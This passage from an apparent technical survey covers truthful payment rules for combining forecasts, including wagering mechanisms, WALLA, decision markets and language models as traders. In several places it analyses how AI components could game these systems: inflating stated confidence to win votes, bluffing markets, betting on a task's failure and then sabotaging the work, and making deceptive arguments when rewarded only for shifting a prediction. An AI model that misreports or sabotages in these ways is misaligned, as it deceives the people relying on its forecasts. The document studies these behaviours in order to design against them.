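In some systems, stating higher confidence immediately increases a component's influence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a vote among 16 answers sampled from one small model, in which an answer marked "very confident" counts three times as much as one marked "uncertain". This beat a plain majority vote on eight classification tasks. The test did not reward the model for winning the vote. If training did, "very confident" would be the best label for every answer, since wrong answers carry no penalty, and the weighted vote would become a plain majority vote again. *Agora* (2026), an auction that assigns tasks to language-model agents, calculates bids from calibrated confidence and cost. Calibration against past results can remove a consistent bias, but an agent trained to win tasks could change its reports after the calibration.

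## Which payment rules make honest reports the best strategy?

Under Hedge, a component can gain influence by exaggerating its forecast because its influence is a nonlinear function of its loss. Wagering mechanisms, in which each component places a wager on its own forecast, instead use payments that are linear in the loss.

### Weighted-score wagering

Lambert, Langford and colleagues, in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (2008), introduced the standard version, weighted-score wagering. A component with wager w_i and score s_i receives a net payment of

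w_i × (s_i − Σ_j w_j s_j / W)

where W is the sum of all the wagers. This is its wager times the gap between its own score and the wager-weighted average score. The scores come from a proper scoring rule scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so no component can lose more than it wagered. A common choice is the quadratic score 1 − (p − x)², where p is the report and x is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

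Suppose three components make the reports below and the event occurs. The weighted average score is 0.705.

| Component | Wager | Report | Score | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.8 | 0.96 | +2.55 |
| B | 10 | 0.6 | 0.84 | +1.35 |
| C | 20 | 0.3 | 0.51 | −3.90 |

The payments sum to zero for any reports, so the mechanism is budget balanced. The sum is Σ w_i s_i minus W times the average score, and these two amounts are equal.

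To see why honesty is best, note that a component's own score also counts towards the average. Collecting the terms gives

w_i (1 − w_i/W) s_i − (w_i/W) Σ_{j≠i} w_j s_j

The factor in front of s_i is positive (7.5 for component A), and the second term depends only on the other components. A component therefore maximises its expected payment by maximising its expected score. Since the scoring rule is proper, it does that by reporting its belief.

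Racetrack betting does not make honest reports the best strategy, because the winners split all the money in proportion to their stakes. Suppose other bettors have put 30 on an event and 10 against it, and a small bettor believes the event has a probability of 0.7. Each unit bet on the event returns 0.7 × 40/30 = 0.93 on average, while each unit bet against it returns 0.3 × 40/10 = 1.20. The bettor therefore does best by betting against an event it considers likely. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) removes this incentive by multiplying all net payoffs by the winners' share of the money. A unit bet on the event then gains 0.10 on average, and a unit bet against it loses 0.30. Replacing the simple win or loss with a proper score turns this game into weighted-score wagering.

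They also prove that the quadratic version is essentially the only smooth rule that meets certain conditions. The rule must treat all components alike, and it must pay a component more when its own report is closer to the truth and less when a rival's report is closer. Splitting a wager among several identities must change nothing, and only the relative sizes of the wagers may matter. The designer can still choose one number, between 0 and 1, that sets how much of each wager is at risk.

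### A sure profit from disagreement

A component can make money from this mechanism without knowing anything about the event. Suppose two components report 0.2 and 0.8, and each wagers 1. Their average score is 0.66 whether or not the event occurs. A third component that wagers 1 and reports 0.5 scores 0.75 in both cases, so it is certain to gain 0.06. Any report between about 0.42 and 0.58 guarantees a profit. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues, 2014) shows that such an opportunity, called arbitrage, exists whenever the other components disagree.

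Arbitrage doesn't make honesty a worse strategy on average. If the third component's true estimate is 0.7, reporting it earns an expected 0.087. The problem with arbitrage is that some of the money goes to a component that only reports an aggregate of the others' forecasts, a strategy described in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). An average of conflicting forecasts is often better than a typical individual forecast, but the learner could have calculated it without paying anyone.

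Chen and colleagues remove the arbitrage opportunity by comparing each component's score with the score of the others' average forecast, instead of with the average of their scores. In the example, the average forecast is 0.5 and scores 0.75, so a component that copies it earns nothing. Honest reports are still optimal. With suitable averages, the operator never loses money and can keep the amount that arbitrage would have paid out.

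### Turning wagers into weights

Freeman and colleagues convert weighted-score wagering into a learning algorithm by treating an expert's weight as its money. Each expert wagers a fraction η of its weight w_i, and its payoff gives the next weight:

new w_i = w_i × (1 − η (ℓ_i − Σ_j w_j ℓ_j))

This is the weighted-score update, or WSU. An expert gains weight when its loss ℓ_i is below the learner's average loss. Because the mechanism is budget balanced, the new weights sum to 1 and the learner doesn't have to rescale them. In the earlier example of three experts, an expert that believed 0.5 did best by reporting about 0.52 when the weights were rescaled. Under WSU, the same expert does best by reporting 0.5, which raises its expected weight from 0.333 to 0.350.

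With squared loss, WSU has exactly the form that Lambert and colleagues derived, so a designer who accepts their conditions can choose only the learning rate η.

The learning rate η has to be small because a single bad round could otherwise take away most of an expert's weight. If experts wagered their full weight, an expert with a weight of 0.1 that was completely wrong while the rest were right would drop to 0.01. With η at 0.015, it drops only to 0.099.

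The regret bound uses the same idea as the bound for the Kelly market, that no expert can own more than everything. If d_t is the best expert's loss in round t minus the learner's, its final weight is

(1/N) × Π_t (1 − η d_t) ≤ 1

Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − x) ≥ −x − x² for x up to 1/2 bounds the regret by (ln N)/η + ηT. Setting η = √(ln N / T) makes this 2√(T ln N), the same bound as for Hedge, so for losses in general, requiring honesty to be the best strategy does not worsen the regret bound.

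Requiring honest reports may increase regret under squared loss. If Hedge averages the forecasts instead of picking one expert, and uses a suitably high learning rate, its total regret is of order ln N for N experts, however many rounds it plays. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether a truthful rule can match this.

One experiment tested WSU on forecasts of American football games from a public contest on the website FiveThirtyEight. More than 15,000 people took part in each of two seasons, but only 302 in the first and 375 in the second predicted all 267 games. The experiment used random groups of those who did as experts. WSU's regret was almost identical to that of the standard straight-line update, and Hedge did better than both. All the algorithms received the same reports, so the comparison doesn't include any harm that misreporting would cause under Hedge.

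### When the learner sees only one report

Under bandit feedback, the learner can consult only one expert per round, for instance because each forecast is expensive. The usual method divides the chosen expert's loss by the probability of choosing it, and counts the other experts' losses as zero. These estimates are correct on average, but an expert chosen with probability 0.001 may get an estimated loss of 1,000. Hedge's exponential formula then gives that expert a tiny positive weight, whereas WSU with η at 0.015 gives it a negative one.

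Freeman and colleagues avoid negative weights by choosing an expert uniformly at random in a fraction γ of the rounds. The experts can't influence this choice, so it doesn't affect their honesty. But the random choices can increase the total loss by as much as γT, and a small γ makes the estimates large and noisy. Choosing γ to balance these effects gives a regret bound of 2(4T)^(2/3) (N ln N)^(1/3). Ordinary bandit algorithms, which don't make honesty the best strategy, achieve regret of order √(TN ln N), and the gap widens as T grows.

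Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, constructed loss sequences on which the regret of WSU-UX, the truthful bandit algorithm, grows as T^(2/3). This showed that the bound is not too pessimistic. The football experiment had suggested that it might be, because WSU-UX did only slightly worse there than a standard bandit algorithm.

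A small correction removes this disadvantage and lowers the regret to order √(TN ln N). Zimmert and Marinov (2024) point out in *Incentive-compatible Bandits* that the linear update approximates Hedge's exponential but omits the second-order term in exp(−x) ≈ 1 − x + x²/2. For a rarely chosen expert, x can be large, so the linear update penalizes that expert too heavily. Their correction multiplies the observed loss by 1 − η/π, where π is the probability of choosing that expert. The learner knows this factor before the expert reports, so the update remains linear in the loss and honest reporting remains optimal.

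Their second algorithm, LB-Prod, reduces the chosen expert's weight in proportion to its actual loss, without dividing that loss. It gives the removed weight to the other experts in proportion to the squares of their own weights. With 10 experts and a million rounds, its regret bound is about 33,400, compared with 143,400 for the original WSU-UX. A third algorithm has regret of order √(TN) in the worst case, but only of order log T if the losses come from a fixed distribution with a clearly best expert.

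### Experts that plan ahead

All these guarantees are for myopic experts. For experts that care about later rounds, truthful rules replace the running weights with lotteries. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) shows that any smooth, anonymous and strictly truthful rule for choosing one winner corresponds to a budget-balanced wagering mechanism with equal wagers. A forecaster's chance of winning under the rule corresponds to its payment in the wagering mechanism.

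In the method of Komiyama and colleagues, the learner holds a lottery for each past event, picking one expert at random and giving it a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is the expert's loss on that event. The learner then follows the expert with the fewest points, and redraws every lottery before the next round. A higher expected loss makes a penalty point more likely, and a point never helps an expert in any future round. Honest reporting is therefore always the best strategy for an expert that treats the events as independent.

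The drawback is noise, because each expert's record reflects on average only one event in N. The regret bound grows with √N instead of √(ln N), a factor about twice as large for 10 experts and 12 times as large for 1,000. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that regret must grow this fast under every truthful rule for forward-looking experts, but they have not proved it.

| Rule | Reports seen per round | Honest for experts that care about | Growth of regret bound |
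|---|---|---|---|
| WSU | All | The next round | √(T ln N) |
| Lotteries | All | Any future rounds | √(TN) log T |
| WSU-UX | One | The next round | T^(2/3) (N ln N)^(1/3) |
| Corrected WSU-UX | One | The next round | √(TN ln N) |
| LB-Prod | One | The next round | √(TN ln T) |
| Lotteries with separate exploration | One | Any future rounds | T^(2/3) N^(1/3) log T |

The stronger guarantee may not be worth the higher regret. In the football experiment, an earlier lottery rule had more regret than WSU, particularly with many experts. Freeman and colleagues also found that experts in their examples gained very little by misreporting to WSU. They recommend WSU in practice, even for forward-looking experts.

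### Wagers that measure an advantage

In WSU, an expert's past record fixes its wager, so the expert has the same influence on every question. But a language model trained on medical texts should count for more on a question about drugs than on one about law. Weighted-score wagering lets an expert choose its own wager, though its best choice is to wager the maximum allowed if it expects to beat the average, and nothing otherwise.

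It also assumes that components learn nothing from one another's wagers. The factor w_i(1 − w_i/W) in front of a component's score depends on the total wager W, which may carry information about the event. Suppose a component believes 0.5 and wagers 1, while the others together wager 2 when the event will occur and 1 when it won't. The factor is 2/3 if the event occurs and 1/2 if it doesn't, so the component does best by reporting 0.57. If the others wager 20 and 10 instead, the best report is 0.51. Lambert and colleagues show that this bias vanishes as each participant's share of the total wealth shrinks.

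WALLA, a mechanism that Luo and colleagues published in July 2026, changes the payment to

w_i × (s_i − b − c w_i)

Here b is a baseline score that depends only on the other components' forecasts and wagers, and c is a positive constant. Because the baseline excludes the component's own score, the factor in front of s_i is the component's own wager. Honest reporting is then the best strategy whatever the others do and however the component forms its beliefs.

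The last term is a charge that grows with the square of the wager. If A is the amount by which a component expects to beat the baseline, its expected payment is

A w_i − c w_i²

The derivative with respect to the wager is A − 2c w_i, so the best wager is A/(2c) if A is positive and zero otherwise. A positive wager is therefore proportional to the component's expected advantage, and equals it when c is 0.5, as in the experiments. A component with an expected score of 0.91 against a baseline of 0.75 wagers 0.16, and one with an expected score below the baseline wagers nothing. The combined forecast weights each component by its wager.

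The same calculation gives the optimal wager for any fixed forecast, even a poor one. A component can also learn how to wager from its own payments, without seeing the other components' reports. It divides each payment by the wager and adds c w_i, which gives the advantage it actually had.

### Arbitrage or normality

The baseline can take two forms. WALLA I uses the wager-weighted average of the others' scores, which permits arbitrage. If the others report 0.2 and 0.8 with equal wagers, a component that reports 0.5 beats this baseline by 0.09 whatever the outcome. WALLA II uses the score of the others' average forecast. For a yes-or-no event, a report that scores better than this average for one outcome scores worse for the other, so no report can guarantee a profit.

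Ruling out arbitrage means giving up normality, the property that a component never gains when, by its own belief, a rival's forecast improves. Suppose a component believes 0.5, one rival reports 1 with a wager of 1, and another reports 0 with a wager of 2. The rivals' wager-weighted average is 1/3, and the component expects an advantage of 0.028. If the first rival switches to 0.5, which matches the component's belief, the average falls to 1/6 because the first rival's report no longer offsets the second's error. The component's expected advantage rises to 0.111, and its best wager quadruples. WALLA I avoids this because a better rival always raises the average score that a component has to beat.

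Both versions give up exact budget balance. Suppose one of two components wagers 1 and scores 1 higher than the other, which wagers almost nothing. With c at 0.5, the winner receives 0.5 and the loser pays almost nothing, so the mechanism has to supply nearly all of that 0.5. This is the worst case, since the deficit on a question never exceeds 0.5, however many components take part.

A larger c reduces this limit and all the optimal wagers in the same proportion, so in theory the combined forecast stays the same. Inside a single program, the subsidy is just a number in memory. If the components belong to different companies, it becomes a real expense, and reducing it also reduces what those companies can earn.

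### WALLA with language models

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four language models from 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A small network attached to each model set the model's wager based on its internal state. The researchers trained only these networks and kept the models' forecasts fixed, so the experiment tests how well the wagers work as weights, but not whether training under WALLA would keep forecasts honest.

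The strongest baseline is stacking, in which one central network takes the internal states of all the models as input and learns to combine them. The table covers MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and MMLU, a general knowledge test. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | MedMCQA accuracy | MedMCQA calibration error | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error |
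|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 79.8% | 3.2 | 87.2% | 8.7 |
| Plain average | 76.5% | 8.1 | 85.2% | 5.1 |
| Stacking | 82.7% | 2.2 | 87.1% | 2.0 |
| WALLA I | 81.2% | 7.6 | 86.8% | 3.3 |
| WALLA I, logarithmic pool | 80.3% | 2.1 | 87.4% | 2.9 |
| WALLA I, calibrated models | 82.5% | 10.6 | 87.7% | 8.2 |

On MedMCQA, WALLA I beat the best single model by 1.4 percentage points and came within 1.5 points of stacking. Some of the gap to stacking probably comes from each wager network having access only to its own model, rather than from the payment rule. On MMLU, the standard version did no better than the best single model.

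WALLA I was also less well calibrated than stacking on both tests. Switching from a linear to a logarithmic pool closed this gap on MedMCQA but lowered accuracy there by 0.9 points. On MMLU, it closed only about a third of the gap. Calibrating the individual models before combining them improved accuracy but worsened the combined forecast's calibration. WALLA II performed about as well as WALLA I, scoring 81.0% on MedMCQA. The models' forecasts were fixed, so they could not exploit arbitrage, and this result therefore doesn't show that arbitrage is harmless.

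The networks appear to have wagered too much. Their training target was the best wager in hindsight, which is never negative. If a model beats the baseline by 0.3 half the time and falls short by 0.3 otherwise, its expected advantage is zero and it should wager nothing, but its average target is 0.15. Luo and colleagues note that their training method encourages models to keep participating. On MMLU, all four models lost money on average, whereas they would have broken even if they had never wagered.

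Other tests used identical copies of one model and gave useful information to only one copy per question. In PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical research, that copy received the abstract of the relevant paper. WALLA I answered 87.0% of questions correctly with four copies and 87.1% with eight. The accuracy of a plain average of the copies' answers fell from 71.7% to 67.2%, because the extra copies reduced the informed copy's share of the average.

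WALLA was less effective at keeping out uninformed copies in BayesX, a synthetic forecasting task. In this task, the evidence moves a starting probability of 0.1 or 0.9 towards 0.5, so the informed copy's forecast is less confident than the others. The table shows the error of the combined forecast, measured as 100 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct probability.

| Method | 4 copies | 8 copies | 12 copies |
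|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 25.6 | 41.1 | 48.7 |
| Weights from stated confidence | 61.4 | 68.5 | 70.8 |
| WALLA I | 2.2 | 5.9 | 12.6 |
| Stacking | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

WALLA did far better than weighting by confidence, which favoured the wrong copies. But its error grew almost sixfold between 4 and 12 copies, while stacking's error hardly changed. The informed copy alone had an error of 3.2, so with eight or more copies, using only that copy would have given a lower error than WALLA. The informed copy placed the largest wager on every question. The uninformed copies should have wagered nothing, but they kept placing small bets, which added up when 11 of them made the same mistake.

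## Can traders profit by misleading the market or steering its decisions?

Wagering mechanisms such as WALLA collect every report before paying anyone. In a market scoring rule, traders take turns, see the price change and may trade more than once. Honesty is therefore guaranteed to be the best strategy only for a trader who trades once, because a trader who expects to trade again may gain by misleading the others first.

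### Bluffing about a coin

*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) analyses a market on whether two coins both landed heads. Alice sees one coin and Bob sees the other. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Suppose the coins are fair, the market is an LMSR with b = 100, and the price opens at the correct prior probability of 0.25.

If Alice sees tails, she knows the contract is worthless. She can trade honestly by lowering the price to 0, which earns her 100 ln(1/0.75), or 28.77. She could instead pretend to have heads by raising the price to 0.5, losing 40.55 on that trade. If Bob believes her and has heads himself, he raises the price to 1. Alice can then bet against the event at almost no cost, and under the logarithmic rule her profit has no upper limit. Honest trading by both therefore can't be an equilibrium.

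Bob has to allow for bluffs. When Alice can choose only between honesty and pretending to have heads, Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium in which she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. If Bob has heads and sees the price rise to 0.5, he gives the event a probability of 0.75 and moves the price there. Bluffing still costs Alice 40.55, but half the time she now earns 138.63 on her second trade. She gains 28.77 on average from bluffing, the same as from honesty.

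Alice's second trade corrects the price, so the final forecast is right, but the bluff harms anyone who uses the price before then. In one game out of 12, the price after Bob's trade is 0.75 for an event that can't have happened.

A trader can also profit by waiting for the other to trade first. If Alice and Bob each trade once and honestly in this market, the first to trade expects to earn 21.58 and the second 34.66, because the second can infer the first trader's coin from the price and so knows the answer.

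The order of profits reverses if the traders have noisy readings of the same fact. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 0.5, and Alice and Bob each have a separate reading that is right 80% of the time. The first to trade expects to earn 19.27 and the second only 12.65, because the second reading partly repeats information already in the price.

The two coins are independent signals, while the two readings are conditionally independent, meaning independent once the true outcome is fixed. Chen and colleagues prove that with conditionally independent signals, trading honestly at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium of an LMSR market with a fixed number of rounds. With independent signals, honest trading is generally not an equilibrium if someone trades more than once. If the number of rounds is unlimited, no equilibrium reveals all the information after a finite number of trades,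 because the second-to-last trader would always prefer to bluff and trade again later.

*The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains the difference in terms of complements and substitutes. The coins are complements because each is worth more to someone who knows the other, so a trader gains by waiting to combine them. Noisy readings are substitutes because a second is worth less than the first, which rewards trading early. In a learner, components that each receive a different part of the input are more like complements, and components that measure the same quantity with separate errors are more like substitutes. The theorems don't cover signals that mix the two kinds of dependence, which are probably common in practice.

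One remedy is to discount the gains and losses in later rounds. For two traders with independent signals, Chen and colleagues prove that under this rule the expected gap between the price and the best forecast from the pooled information falls exponentially with the number of trades. The traders may still bluff along the way. In the coin market, if Bob believed Alice's bluff, she would still earn an unlimited profit, whatever the discount.

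### Prices that reach the pooled information

Bluffing may delay a correct price without preventing it. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) considers a market scoring rule with infinitely many trading rounds and any strictly proper score. If the security is "separable", its price converges in every Nash equilibrium to the value that traders could work out by pooling their information.

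A security is non-separable if its price can get stuck before it reflects what the traders collectively know. In an example equivalent to Ostrovsky's, two traders each see one of two fair coins, and a contract pays 1 if the coins match. Whichever side its own coin shows, each trader gives a match a probability of 0.5, so neither has a reason to move the price from 0.5, even though together they know whether the coins match. Formally, a security is non-separable if, for some prior beliefs, every trader's expected value for it always equals the same number v, even though the security may be worth something else.

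Separable securities include the contract on two heads, any contract that pays 1 in one state of the world and 0 in all others, and any security whose value is the sum of the traders' signals.

The proof follows an observer who sees only the trades, and whose beliefs converge as trading continues. If they converged while the observer was still unsure of the security's value, separability would imply that some trader could expect a profit from correcting the price, and that this profit would not shrink to zero in later rounds. A trader who never took it would not be maximising its gains, so this can't happen in equilibrium.

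The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so we can't use it to predict how accurate the price will be after a given number of trades. Ostrovsky also leaves open whether an equilibrium always exists without discounting. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out that a small change in the traders' private information can destroy separability.

### Language models as traders

The theorem also assumes fully rational traders. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested language models on four separable securities, for which the theory predicts successful aggregation. Three models traded in a fixed order in an LMSR market for three, six or nine rounds. Each security's value depended on three independent signals, each equally likely to be yes or no. Together, the traders always had enough information to determine that value.

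Each trader saw one signal in three of the tests, and two in the fourth, where they had to infer the missing one. A market counts as successful in the table if its final price was within 0.1 of the contract's true value. The table compares the four strongest of the twelve teams from January 2026 with four teams of newer models from April (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a mixture of the three).

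| Test | Contract pays if | Actual signals | Success, January | Success, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 22.2% | 16.7% |

Across all 1,772 markets in the first January wave, the median probability of the correct outcome was almost 1 in the easy and medium tests, 0.73 in the hard test and 0.5 in the very hard one.

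To solve the very hard test, a trader must learn from a price that doesn't move. Trader 1 sees two yes signals, can't tell whether the missing signal is also yes, and sets the price at 0.5. The others can infer that trader 1 did not see two noes, because it would then have set the price at 0. Trader 2 also sees two yes signals and leaves the price at 0.5. Trader 3 can now work out its missing signal. If that signal were no, trader 2 would have seen one yes and one no, ruled out a second no from trader 1's price, and raised the price to 1. Trader 2 didn't, so the missing signal must be yes and the contract is worthless.

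Newer models mostly replaced confident errors with indecision. In the very hard test, the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer fell from 30.3% for all the January teams to 10.4% for the April teams, while the share that ended near 0.5 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. A learner that acted on these prices would make fewer confident mistakes but usually get no information. Each test used only one set of actual signals, so a team could also succeed through bias. For example, the weaker January teams drifted to about 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard tests, which was on the correct side of 0.5 in only one of them.

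In half the markets, the models were told to consider future rounds, and in the other half they were told to consider only the current one. The choice of instruction made no detectable difference to accuracy, although the experiment could have missed a small effect. Allowing public comments also made no detectable difference.

The models withheld information in their comments but showed little sign of planning. A trader has nothing to lose by revealing its signal on its last turn, yet traders 1 and 2 did not become more open on theirs. The models revealed their signals more often in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where round 6 is no one's last turn. Galanis suggests that they were matching patterns, because markets could last 3, 6 or 9 rounds. The analysis of comments covers only the January models, so it doesn't show whether newer models can plan a bluff.

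### Manipulators from outside

Some traders want to change the price for reasons outside the market, such as influencing a decision that depends on the price. Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that such traders can make prices more accurate. The manipulators' bets carry no information about the event, so better-informed traders can profit by betting against them.

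Suppose a contract is worth 0.60 and trades at 0.65. Finding out its true value costs 10, and an investigator can sell 100 contracts. The gain is at most 5, so nobody investigates. If a manipulator pushes the price to 0.80, the possible gain rises to 20, so investigating becomes worthwhile. The investigator may then sell until the price is closer to 0.60 than it was before the manipulation.

In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator has a target price and incurs a loss proportional to the square of the price's distance from it. The other traders don't know the exact target, but they know its average and adjust for it. The average target therefore has no effect on prices, and more uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate by making information more profitable. An earlier version, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes, among other things, that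 traders are risk neutral and can put effort into becoming better informed. They also need enough money to act on what they learn.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues ran laboratory markets in which some traders had an incentive to influence the forecasts of people who saw only the prices. These traders tried to manipulate the prices. Hanson says in *Rah Price Manipulators* that laboratory and field tests have confirmed that manipulators can't reduce accuracy. But in another laboratory experiment, well-funded manipulators with a single aim destroyed the market's ability to aggregate information. Galanis cites a field experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi shifted prices at random in 817 prediction markets and found that the effect was still present after 60 days.

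The argument is weaker inside a learner. A trained classifier can't look for new information in response to a wrong price, and a component with little wealth can't bet enough to correct it. The argument could apply to components that can search for evidence and have the budget to trade on it.

### When the price chooses the action

A trader needs no outside motive to distort prices if the market's forecasts determine what the learner does. In a decision market, traders forecast the result of each possible action, and the learner chooses an action based on those forecasts. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, identifies the difficulty that the learner can check only the forecasts for the action it takes.

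Suppose a learner chooses between actions A and B by taking the one with the higher forecast chance of success. The current forecasts are 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B. A trader agrees about A but has good reason to think B's chance is 0.6. The market uses the LMSR with b = 100 and cancels all trades on the action the learner doesn't take.

An honest trader raises B to 0.6. The learner still takes A, the market cancels the trades on B, and the trader earns nothing. A dishonest trader also lowers A to 0.5. The learner then takes B, and the trader expects to earn

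100 × (0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7)) = 19.20

The trader loses nothing by giving a false forecast for A, because the learner never takes A and never finds out how it would have turned out. The learner's chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The trader misreports only to profit from its knowledge about B, and has no other interest in B.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, repair the incentives by making the choice partly random. The learner gives every action a positive probability. If it takes an action that had probability π, it divides the payments for that action's forecasts by π. The expected payment for each forecast is then

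π × (ordinary payment / π) = ordinary payment

so a trader does as well as if the learner tried every action and scored every forecast.

Suppose the learner now takes the action with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time. An honest trader expects to earn 19.20 from correcting the forecast for B, even though the learner usually takes A. Dishonestly lowering the forecast for A to 0.5 no longer increases this amount and has an expected cost of 19.27, so a trader who does both expects to lose 0.07 overall.

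*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates the theorem that incentives in this kind of market are strictly proper only if the learner randomises, giving every action a positive probability. It also describes an exception. If forecasters report simultaneously, each may be unsure what the others will say and therefore which action the learner will take. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty makes randomisation unnecessary, and the learner can use a fixed rule.

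### The cost of honest decisions

The learner must sometimes take an action that it expects to be worse. In the example, this lowers its chance of success only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.79. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points to a larger problem: small probabilities cause highly variable rewards and large possible losses for the learner.

| Outcome for the honest trader | Probability | Payment |
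|---|---|---|
| Learner takes A | 95% | 0 |
| Learner takes B and succeeds | 3% | +1,386 |
| Learner takes B and fails | 2% | −1,119 |

The average is still 19.20, but the standard deviation is 287, compared with 61 in a market that always tests B. The market maker's maximum loss on a yes-or-no contract that opens at 0.5 also grows, from the normal 69 to 6,931 if the learner takes the action only 1% of the time.

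These payments are especially a problem for components with limited wealth. A component with a wealth of 100 can't pay 1,119, so the designer must restrict it to smaller bets on unlikely actions. The market then learns slowly about the actions it currently rates as bad.

Bandit algorithms have the same difficulty because they divide the chosen option's loss by the probability of choosing it, just as a decision market divides traders' scores. This is called importance weighting. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses a decision market to train several agents on bandit problems, where the agents have different information about which action is best.

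*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that randomising the decision makes honesty optimal only for myopic forecasters. Traders who can return to the market may still bluff or wait, as they can in an ordinary prediction market.

A designer who needs only a good decision can avoid the random choice by asking an expert for a recommendation and paying it a fixed share of the resulting reward. In the example, an expert with a 1% share would recommend A, because 1% of 0.8 is more than 1% of 0.6. But this payment gives the expert no strict incentive to report honestly about the action it doesn't recommend, so the learner gets less information.

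### Forecasts that change the outcome

Randomising over actions doesn't help if the forecast affects the event. A forecast that a server will overload may lead a program to reroute traffic and prevent the overload. A forecast that a task will fail may lead the learner to give the task less computation, causing it to fail.

Suppose that once the market publishes a price r, the event has a probability of 0.3 + 0.5r. The only accurate price is 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. If many small traders take the price as given, the price should settle at 0.6. At a price of 0.5, for example, the event has a probability of 0.55, so traders buy.

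A trader large enough to set the price behaves differently. Under a quadratic market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price from p to r receives the old forecast's squared error minus the new one's. If nobody trades afterwards, the expected payment works out as

r(0.6 − p) + p² − 0.6p

The trader's expected profit is largest at r = 1 when p is 0.5, and at r = 0 when p is 0.7. The trader therefore overshoots the accurate price as far as it can. When p is 0.7, moving to the accurate price of 0.6 earns an expected 0.01, while moving to 0 earns 0.07. The move to 0 earns more because it lowers the event's probability to 0.3, which makes the expected score of the previous forecast much worse. In an ordinary market, the trader can't change that score.

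The distortion is small if the price has little influence on the outcome. If the outcome's probability is 0.54 + 0.1r, where r is the price, the accurate price is still 0.6, and a trader starting from 0.5 does best by moving the price to about 0.61. Designers can therefore reduce the problem by limiting how strongly any one price affects the outcome, or how far any one trader can move the price.

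Some components can change the outcome without moving the price. A component that trades on whether a task will succeed, and also does part of the work, could bet on failure and then do the work badly. If the price of success is 0.9, each contract on failure costs 0.1 and pays 1 if the task fails. The designer can prevent this by barring components that do the work from betting on failure.

### Paying for movement instead of accuracy

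A market scoring rule rewards a trader for moving the forecast towards the actual outcome and penalizes it for moving the forecast away. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested a scheme they call market making, in which the trader's only aim is to move another model's prediction. One copy of a language model, the market maker, answers a question and states a probability. A second copy, the trader, writes an argument intended to shift that probability as far as possible. The market maker then gives a new judgment based on the trader's arguments so far. The exchange ends after ten judgments, or when the last three probabilities lie within 0.2 of each other.

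Gho and colleagues compared the market maker's final accuracy with its initial accuracy. They used 16 models and five sets of questions, covering common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday dilemmas (Scruples), common-sense knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) and two kinds of moral judgment from the ETHICS collection. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Model family | Misconceptions | Dilemmas | Common sense | Everyday morality | Justice |
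|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around the averages. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 11 to 18 points on every question set, while the largest open GPT model lost accuracy on four of the five. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set.

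It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the trader. The market maker answered once in the baseline and up to ten times in the full procedure. Gho and colleagues report no test in which it reconsidered its answer as often without receiving any arguments. They do report accuracy up to 8% higher than in a debate between models.

The experiment also provides little evidence about incentives, because the trader followed an instruction in its prompt and neither model gained or lost anything. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that the trader's goal could encourage deceptive arguments and that they assumed good faith. If training rewarded the trader only for moving the prediction, a false argument that shifted it from 0.9 to 0.2 would receive a larger reward than a true one that shifted it from 0.9 to 0.95. A market scoring rule would penalize the trader for the false argument once the correct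 answer was known, but this works only for questions whose answers someone can eventually check.

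## When does market aggregation withstand bad, hostile or correlated components?

When someone can check the answers, a component that makes a false forecast loses some of the wealth it needs to influence later forecasts. In a market of Kelly bettors, a hostile trader that starts with a share w of the total wealth can therefore add at most ln(1/(1 − w)) to the market's total log loss, however long it plays. For a 10% share, the limit is 0.105.

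### The budget bound

To derive the limit, treat all the other traders as one trader with an initial wealth of 1 − w, whose forecast is the wealth-weighted average of their reports. The bound that Beygelzimer and colleagues prove for every Kelly trader then applies to the whole group:

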